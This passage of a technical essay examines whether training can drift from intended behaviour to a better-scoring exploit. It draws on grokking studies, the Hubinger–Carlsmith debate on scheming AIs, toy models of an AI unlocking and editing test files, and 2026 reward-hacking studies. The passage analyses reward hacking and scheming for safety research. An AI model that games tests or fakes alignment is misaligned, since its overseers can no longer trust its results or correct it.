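- **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400:** the training loss fell, but the network made no use of the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400:** the network gradually shifted from memorised answers to the waves. The training and test losses stayed flat.
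- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000:** the network shed its memorised answers, and the test loss fell suddenly.

Weight decay, the slight shrinking of all the weights at each step, probably drives the second and third phases. The sum of the squared weights fell during both, and a network that uses the waves can fit the training data with smaller weights than one that memorises it. Grokking took much longer with less weight decay and did not happen without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

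*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes this kind of drift mathematically. When weight decay is weak, training first moves quickly to a set of points where the loss has no slope, then drifts slowly along that set towards smaller weights. The drift takes time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay strength.

The earlier example with loss (ab − 1)² behaves this way. Plain gradient descent stays at the zero-loss setting (100, 0.01) if it starts there. Weight decay adds a slope along the zero-loss curve, so with very small steps the parameters drift along it towards (1, 1). As they drift, a² − b² shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), falling from about 10,000 to 1 in a time of about 4.6/λ.

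### Whether the gradient points at distant solutions

Some writers on AI alignment draw a broader conclusion from grokking, most fully in the LessWrong post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*. According to the post, the gradient points mostly towards memorisation but also, from the start, slightly towards the distant general solution. Training builds both at once, and the general solution takes over when it is accurate enough. If this holds more widely, a developer couldn't rely on a large basin to preserve the intended behaviour, because a better-scoring algorithm might be forming unnoticed in the same network.

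The modular-addition results support part of this. The memorising network was already in the basin of the general solution, in the sense of "basin" used earlier, so it didn't have to wander until it found a way out of a trap. Nanda and colleagues computed each gradient from the full training set, so there was no batch noise to carry the network over a barrier. The change to the general solution was also invisible in the training and test losses for thousands of epochs.

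The claim about the very start has less support. During the first 1,400 epochs, the network didn't use the frequencies it later relied on. Faint traces of them might already have been in the weights, but this would not mean that the gradient had located one particular distant solution. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the waves in a similar network to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which training amplifies components that happened to start out well placed. If many combinations of frequencies work, training only has to strengthen some of the frequencies already present.

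The conclusion can't hold in general, because it fails for parity. The network can represent a perfect solution, but with 30 bits the gradient at a random start contains almost no information about it. Gradient descent can improve two algorithms at once only if a slight improvement in each reduces the loss or the weight penalty. A slightly stronger wave already helps in modular addition, but computing the parity of most of the bits doesn't help predict the parity of all of them.

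The post's author was unsure whether the finding extends to large language models, which have far less spare capacity relative to their data. Nanda later reviewed *A mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*, his first account of this work, and wrote that people often overrate it.

### Misaligned low-loss regions

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer explanation based on two regions of the landscape. The first contains all the networks with a low loss on the training examples, and the second contains all those with a low loss on the held-out examples. A network in the overlap has learned the task. In this account, grokking happens when training enters the first region long before it reaches the overlap.

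*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark) traces grokking to a mismatch between training and test loss. As the weights grow, the training loss typically falls and stays low, in an L shape, while the test loss falls and then rises again, in a U shape. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data and still fail on new examples.

Tian and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, using half of the pairs. With a random split, the network grokked. They then changed only the split, so that a pair such as (3, 8) and its mirror image (8, 3) were always in the same half. The network still memorised its training half, but its accuracy on the other half stayed low in all ten runs, each with a different split. As they kept fewer mirror pairs together, grokking gradually returned.

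Another possible, simpler explanation for this result is that the network had too little information. A random half of the pairs includes about 75% of the distinct sums in at least one order, while the mirrored split includes only 50%. But the random 30% of pairs that Nanda and colleagues used covered only about 51% of the distinct sums, and their network still generalised. They used a different network and modulus, and perhaps stronger weight decay, so other settings or longer training might produce grokking on the mirrored split too.

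The networks that failed to generalise still developed some stronger frequencies, though much less clearly than those that grokked. Early signs of a general algorithm therefore don't guarantee that the network will generalise.

The claim that misalignment is the root cause is harder to assess. If every network that fits the training data also fits the held-out data, delayed generalisation is impossible almost by definition. Nobody can measure the regions directly, so Tian and colleagues trained networks with many combinations of step size and weight decay and counted the outcomes. As they added data, fewer networks memorised without generalising, and more learned the training and held-out data together. However, none of these networks grokked, so the comparison can't show that better alignment makes grokking disappear. Nanda and colleagues provide more direct support, because the delay disappeared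 when they used enough training data.

Both accounts can be right. The training data determine whether a network can fit them without learning the task, and weight decay can then move the network from a memorising solution to a generalising one. Neither account requires a loss barrier between the two solutions.

### Exploits with and without partial credit

These results suggest that a better-scoring exploit is easiest to reach when a weak version of it already raises the score. For example, a model might score slightly higher by treating a few familiar test inputs as special cases. This behavior could strengthen gradually, like a faint response to the box in the shortcut experiments, while the model still solves most tasks as intended.

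Suppose the score improves only if the model finds the tests, gets permission to change them and edits them consistently. This resembles a target with a large leap. The honest model may have a path to the exploit along which the loss never rises, and still get almost no signal to follow it. The comparison is loose because the theorems are about independent input bits rather than sequences of actions.

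Training on other tasks could teach a model the missing steps. If it learned to find and read test files while debugging, and to request permissions while installing software, it would only have to discover the last step.

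## Can training cross from intended behaviour to an exploit?

Writers on AI alignment have argued about this mostly through the example of scheming. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Unlike the behaviour of a model that edits tests, a schemer's behaviour during training can look exactly as intended. But in both cases, training has produced one kind of model, another kind would earn more reward, and it is unclear whether small changes to the parameters lead from the first to the second.

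### A goal that changes all at once

The best-known example comes from a 2022 talk by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He imagines a model whose goal is to collect gold coins within the current episode, the stretch of activity over which training adds up reward. The model understands how its training works, but it loses some reward because its goal only roughly matches what training rewards. Gradient descent then removes the time limit, so the goal becomes collecting gold coins forever. The model now has a reason to do whatever training rewards, because it can collect more coins later if training doesn't change its goal. Its reward therefore jumps to about the highest level that its understanding allows. Hubinger considers removing the time limit a short and simple modification.

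Carlsmith objects that a change can be simple to describe without being small in the parameters. The gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, so SGD can reach a better goal only by a continuous path on which each tiny change increases the reward, and he doubts the gold-coin story provides one. Extending the time horizon slightly may not produce scheming, particularly if the model still could not escape further training within the longer horizon. It could even reduce the reward, because the model might give up something that training rewards now to get more coins just after the episode.

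He also questions the assumption that a model stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it. If the goal is spread over many habits and rules of thumb, changing it means changing many parts of the network together. As an analogy, he considers a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, and doubts that any tiny change to the man's synapses would make him devote himself to the distant future.

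Hubinger also discussed gradual change in the talk, but for a different modification, in which a model replaces its rough goals with a pointer to its own understanding of the training objective. He suggested that a new circuit could form beside the old ones and take over as it proved more useful. Carlsmith describes a similar route to scheming. One long-term drive among many might already produce a little scheming, and training could then strengthen it because each increase raises the reward. This route avoids the hop, but the first long-term drive has to arise for some other reason.

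Carlsmith calls incrementalism a relatively strong objection but does not think it settles the matter. He warns that intuitions about what small steps can achieve in a very high-dimensional space are unreliable, and compares them to the mistaken belief that eyes could not have evolved. He adds that SGD may work as well as it does because such spaces often contain routes that nobody expected.

Neither point shows that a route exists in a given case. Eyes could evolve gradually because a simple light-sensitive patch is already useful, so the example shows only that people overlook useful intermediate stages. Large parities have no such stages, and training fails on them. SGD's general success is also partly due to researchers keeping the tasks and network designs that train well.

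### Whether the route matters

If SGD does find a path across, the argument about small steps becomes irrelevant. Carlsmith notes in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* that enough training would then lead to whichever kind of model SGD favours overall. Schemers might have an advantage because their goals can be simpler, and a disadvantage because they have to do extra reasoning.

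Hubinger draws a related contrast between high and low path dependence. With high path dependence, similar training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each run learned first. With low path dependence, similar runs all converge on essentially the same simple solution. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but he considered both plausible, as well as a range of cases in between.

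As evidence for high path dependence, he cites a study in which copies of BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, performed very differently on new kinds of examples. But models that differ on such examples can score almost equally on the task they were trained for, as Juneja and colleagues found for two clusters of such copies. The study therefore shows that chance can decide between solutions of similar loss, though it does not show that a model stays at a worse solution when a better one is available.

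His other example is closer to the case of a better-scoring exploit. In reinforcement learning, runs with identical set-ups sometimes learn a task and sometimes fail badly. The failed runs did not reach a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that the same algorithm can find, but a trap, a plateau or a lack of lucky attempts could explain this.

As evidence for low path dependence, Hubinger cites grokking and work by Mingard and colleagues. Mingard and colleagues compared how likely gradient descent is to find a particular solution with how likely random weights are to produce it, counting only random networks that perform well. The probabilities were fairly similar, which suggests that the details of the descent matter little. But the trained networks started from random weights, so we can't infer from this what happens when a network that has already learned the intended behaviour continues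 training.

Hubinger also suggests that training in a very high-dimensional space may be able to reach essentially all of the lowest-loss solutions and select the simplest. Experiments by Di Carlo and colleagues are evidence against this for a network that has settled, because noise drove their networks back towards the region they came from.

The LessWrong post on basins and algorithms, discussed in the previous section, supports the stronger claim that gradient descent is good at reaching distant optima regardless of its path. But the post's evidence, grokking, doesn't cover exploits that increase reward only when complete.

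### An exploit that takes two steps

An invented example shows how an exploit that pays only when complete can create a barrier, and what kind of extra dimension removes it. Suppose a model can cheat by unlocking the test files and editing them. It takes these steps with probabilities a and b, and decides on each without regard to the other. Compared with honest work, completing both steps earns 1 and completing only one costs 0.5, perhaps because the program then crashes. The expected extra reward is:

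ab − 0.5[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)] = 2ab − 0.5(a + b)

If a and b are both 0.01, the derivative of the reward with respect to a is 2b − 0.5, or −0.48, and the derivative with respect to b is the same. Gradient updates therefore reduce both probabilities. Raising the probability of one step increases the reward only if the probability of the other is above 0.25.

No detour exists in these two dimensions. The same expression can be written as:

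2(a − ¼)(b − ¼) − ⅛

Any route from (0.01, 0.01) to (1, 1) has to take a or b past ¼. When one of them equals ¼, the product is zero and the expected reward is −0.125, compared with −0.0098 at the start. Every route therefore crosses a valley in the reward, which is a ridge in the loss.

Adding parameters does not necessarily help. A million weights might determine a and b, but the reward depends on those weights only through these two probabilities, so every path still has to cross the valley. A parameter that raises both probabilities together doesn't help either, because making the two steps equally likely doesn't make them happen in the same attempt. If a and b both equal s, the reward is 2s² − s, which falls as s rises from 0 to 0.25.

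Now add a parameter m, the probability that the model commits to both steps as one plan. When it does not, it chooses them separately as before. The expected reward becomes:

m + (1 − m)[2ab − 0.5(a + b)]

At the same starting point, where m is zero, the reward rises at a rate of about 1.01 per unit of m. It keeps rising until m reaches 1, so the valley is gone. In a language model, m might correspond to the probability of writing a plan to unlock and edit the tests, if the model then reliably carries it out.

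In this example, Carlsmith's incrementalism is correct about the landscape with only a and b. Once m is available, the high-dimensional space does offer a way around the barrier, as the reply claims, but the extra dimension has to represent the joint plan.

### Why a rare choice grows slowly

Even when the reward rises all the way to the exploit, the slope may be almost flat. Networks don't adjust probabilities such as m directly. They usually produce a score for each option, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With two options, and the honest option's logit fixed at zero, the probability of the exploit is:

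p = e^z / (1 + e^z)

Here z is the exploit's logit. If the exploit earns D more than honest work, the slope of the expected reward with respect to z is Dp(1 − p). A change in z then changes p at a rate of p(1 − p), so the small factor appears twice:

dp/dt = D p²(1 − p)²

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, for very small steps. The table shows how long p takes to reach one half under this formula. For comparison, the last column gives the time under the usual classifier loss, −ln p, if the exploit were the correct answer in every training example.

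| Starting probability of the exploit | Time when training uses rewards | Time when labels name the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 13 / D | 3.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 108 / D | 5.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,013 / D | 7.9 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million / D | 14.8 |

When training uses rewards and p is small, a starting probability ten times smaller makes training take about ten times longer. With labels, it adds only about 2.3 units of time. The honest model solves 95% of its tasks and could reach 100% by editing tests, so D is 0.05. If it starts with a one-in-a-million chance of editing them and the step size is 0.1, learning to do so from rewards takes about 200 million steps. Half of those steps raise the probability from one in a million to two in a million.

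These figures assume an exact gradient, which includes the effect of actions that the model almost never takes. In practice, training estimates the gradient from sampled attempts, and the rewards provide no information about the exploit until one of those attempts contains it. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the exploit and each update uses 1,000 attempts, there is a 61% chance that no exploit appears in the first 500 updates. Training may therefore end before the exploit appears, even though the landscape has no barrier here.

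By this formula, training with the exact gradient always drives p towards 1 if p starts above zero and D is positive. Mei and colleagues proved in 2020 that, when every action in every situation has its own logit, training with the exact gradient approaches the best possible reward, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Li and colleagues showed in 2021 that this can still take exponentially long, even when the model initially chooses all actions with equal probability. Neither result covers neural networks, where changing one weight affects many choices at once.

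The two-step exploit can produce such a wait if the model remembers what it has done. Suppose it can edit the tests only after unlocking them. Let a be the probability of the first step and b the probability of continuing once it has taken that step. The expected extra reward is then:

a(1.5b − 0.5)

This landscape has a path along which the reward never falls, because raising b first never reduces it, and raising a increases it once b is above ⅓. But training moves both probabilities at the same time. When both start at 0.01, the logit of a initially falls about 32 times as fast as the logit of b rises. It takes more than 10¹⁵ units of time for b to reach ⅓, and by then a has dropped to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. In sampled training, the model would have stopped taking the first step long before then.

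The outcome depends heavily on what the model learned from other tasks. If they had already taught it to edit files whenever it has access, b might start at 0.4. Unlocking the tests would then increase expected reward from the beginning, so a would rise instead of falling.

### A small policy steered into a known exploit

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, September 2026) comes closest to measuring the loss landscape between an intended behaviour and an exploit. It introduces a method for moving a trained network through nearby parameter settings while preserving its performance. The method uses the Hessian to find directions in which the loss has little curvature, takes a step in one of them, and then corrects any drop in performance with a few steps of gradient descent. It can also select, from these nearly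 flat directions, those that increase some other quantity.

One test used a simulated boat race on a ring of eight grid squares, with a clockwise arrow on every second square. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 3 for entering an arrow square clockwise. The designers want the agent to circle the track, but it can also step on and off the same arrow repeatedly.

The researchers trained ten networks, each with 15,749 parameters, on a different reward, the agent's progress round the track, so all ten learned to circle it. They then moved each network through parameter space for 120 steps, keeping an estimate of the points-based reward roughly constant while making the agent's actions as different as possible from its original actions. With three of the ten networks, the agent ended up stepping on and off a single arrow and making no net progress.

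This is good evidence that a nearly level path can connect an intended behaviour to an exploit. The other seven walks don't show that a barrier stopped them, since the steering favoured any difference in behaviour rather than the exploit in particular.

The experiment gives much less evidence about whether ordinary training would move from the intended behaviour to the exploit. A lap takes eight moves and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping on and off an arrow four times also takes eight moves and earns 4 points. Because the scores are equal, the points do not favour switching from one to the other, and in the experiment the steering caused the switch.

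Huang, Ostrow and colleagues report that networks trained from scratch on the points alone find the exploit. This shows that the exploit is easy to reach from a random start, perhaps because it needs only two alternating moves, but leaves open whether a network that already circles the track would abandon that behaviour.

In another of their tests, which used a simulated four-legged robot, their walk through parameter space changed the robot's actions while keeping its reward at the original level. Random parameter changes that altered its actions by the same amount cut the reward by more than half. A trained policy can therefore change along some paths without losing reward, even though most directions lead to worse performance.

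Such routes can lead to better behaviour as well as to exploits, since equal reward in training allows both. In a task where an agent follows a smell to its source, a walk of the same kind reached a policy that succeeded more than twice as often as the original when the wind changed direction partway through.

The method also works on larger networks, though it has not yet been shown to work on an exploit. In an image classifier with 22 million parameters, the researchers changed the weights by only 1.3% and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Yet the network's internal responses to images became less similar to the original network's than an untrained network's responses are. The researchers held the outputs nearly fixed during that walk, so the result shows how much can change inside a network while its behaviour stays almost the same.

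### Clues from language models

Perhaps no one has made a comparable measurement on a language model yet. It would require an honest version and an exploiting version of the same model, and a record of the reward along paths between them. Several studies from 2026 provide parts of this evidence.

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compared versions of a language model that had learned mathematical reasoning by different methods. Each method had trained a small set of additions to the original weights. The study moved in a straight line from one version to another by mixing their additions in varying proportions, and measured the loss on correct answers to school mathematics problems along the way. The loss changed steadily between two pairs of versions, from 2.06 to 4.93 for one and from 4.93 to 2.25 for the other. The study concludes that these versions share a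 basin.

For a third pair, the study reports a sharp barrier. Past the halfway point, the loss rose from 3.82 to 7.06 and then to 8.64. These values alone show a steep rise, but not the later fall that would complete a barrier. The measure also penalises a model that normally writes a long explanation before its answer, as one of this pair does. None of the versions was an exploit, and the study tested only straight lines between models.

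Other researchers have looked for signs of a transition during fine-tuning. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no reproducible shift in the model's internal representations that predicted when the wider misbehaviour would begin. The representations drifted back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. After the researchers evened out superficial differences in the training data, models could cycle repeatedly between misalignment and realignment.

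These cycles make a lasting barrier between the two behaviours unlikely in the models tested. But the training data changed between phases, which changed the loss landscape too, so the cycles don't show that a model would cross from one behaviour to the other while the objective stayed the same.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares clean training runs with runs in which the model learned an exploit. The main directions in which training changed the weights shifted much more in the exploit runs. Restricting the gradient to directions taken from clean training delayed the exploit on mathematical reasoning tasks and better preserved performance.

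This fits the idea that an exploit depends on particular directions in parameter space, as the two-step exploit depended on m. The shift in direction could be a result of learning the exploit rather than its cause. The restriction tests the idea more directly because it changes where training can go. It delayed the exploit but did not rule it out, so the permitted directions may still have contained a slower route.

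*Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how language models learn to exploit a reward, provides the clearest evidence on starting probabilities. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on example solutions, then trained it by reinforcement learning. When they removed the examples containing exploits from the fine-tuning data, exploitation stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, while the true reward settled at about 0.78.

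The softmax calculation predicts this pattern. Worked examples can quickly make a rare behaviour more common, because they act like labels, and rewards can then strengthen it. Without the examples, the behaviour may be too rare for rewards to affect it. But a barrier in the landscape or a run that ended too soon could produce the same result. Restoring a small, controlled number of exploit examples would help to distinguish these explanations. If the cause is a plateau, the delay should be roughly inversely proportional to the behaviour's starting probability.

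The researchers also tried subtracting a fixed penalty whenever they detected an exploit during reinforcement learning. This changes the landscape, because a large enough penalty makes D negative. Increasing the penalty reduced the exploitation rate on two sets of coding problems outside the training tasks, from 0.38 to 0.15 on one and from 0.14 to 0.03 on the other.

A penalty also becomes less effective as the exploit becomes rarer. In the two-option formula with a negative D, reducing the exploit's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 takes a time of about 900/|D|. Reducing it further to 1 in 10,000 takes about ten times as long. The probability never reaches zero, so some chance of the exploit remains if later training rewards it.
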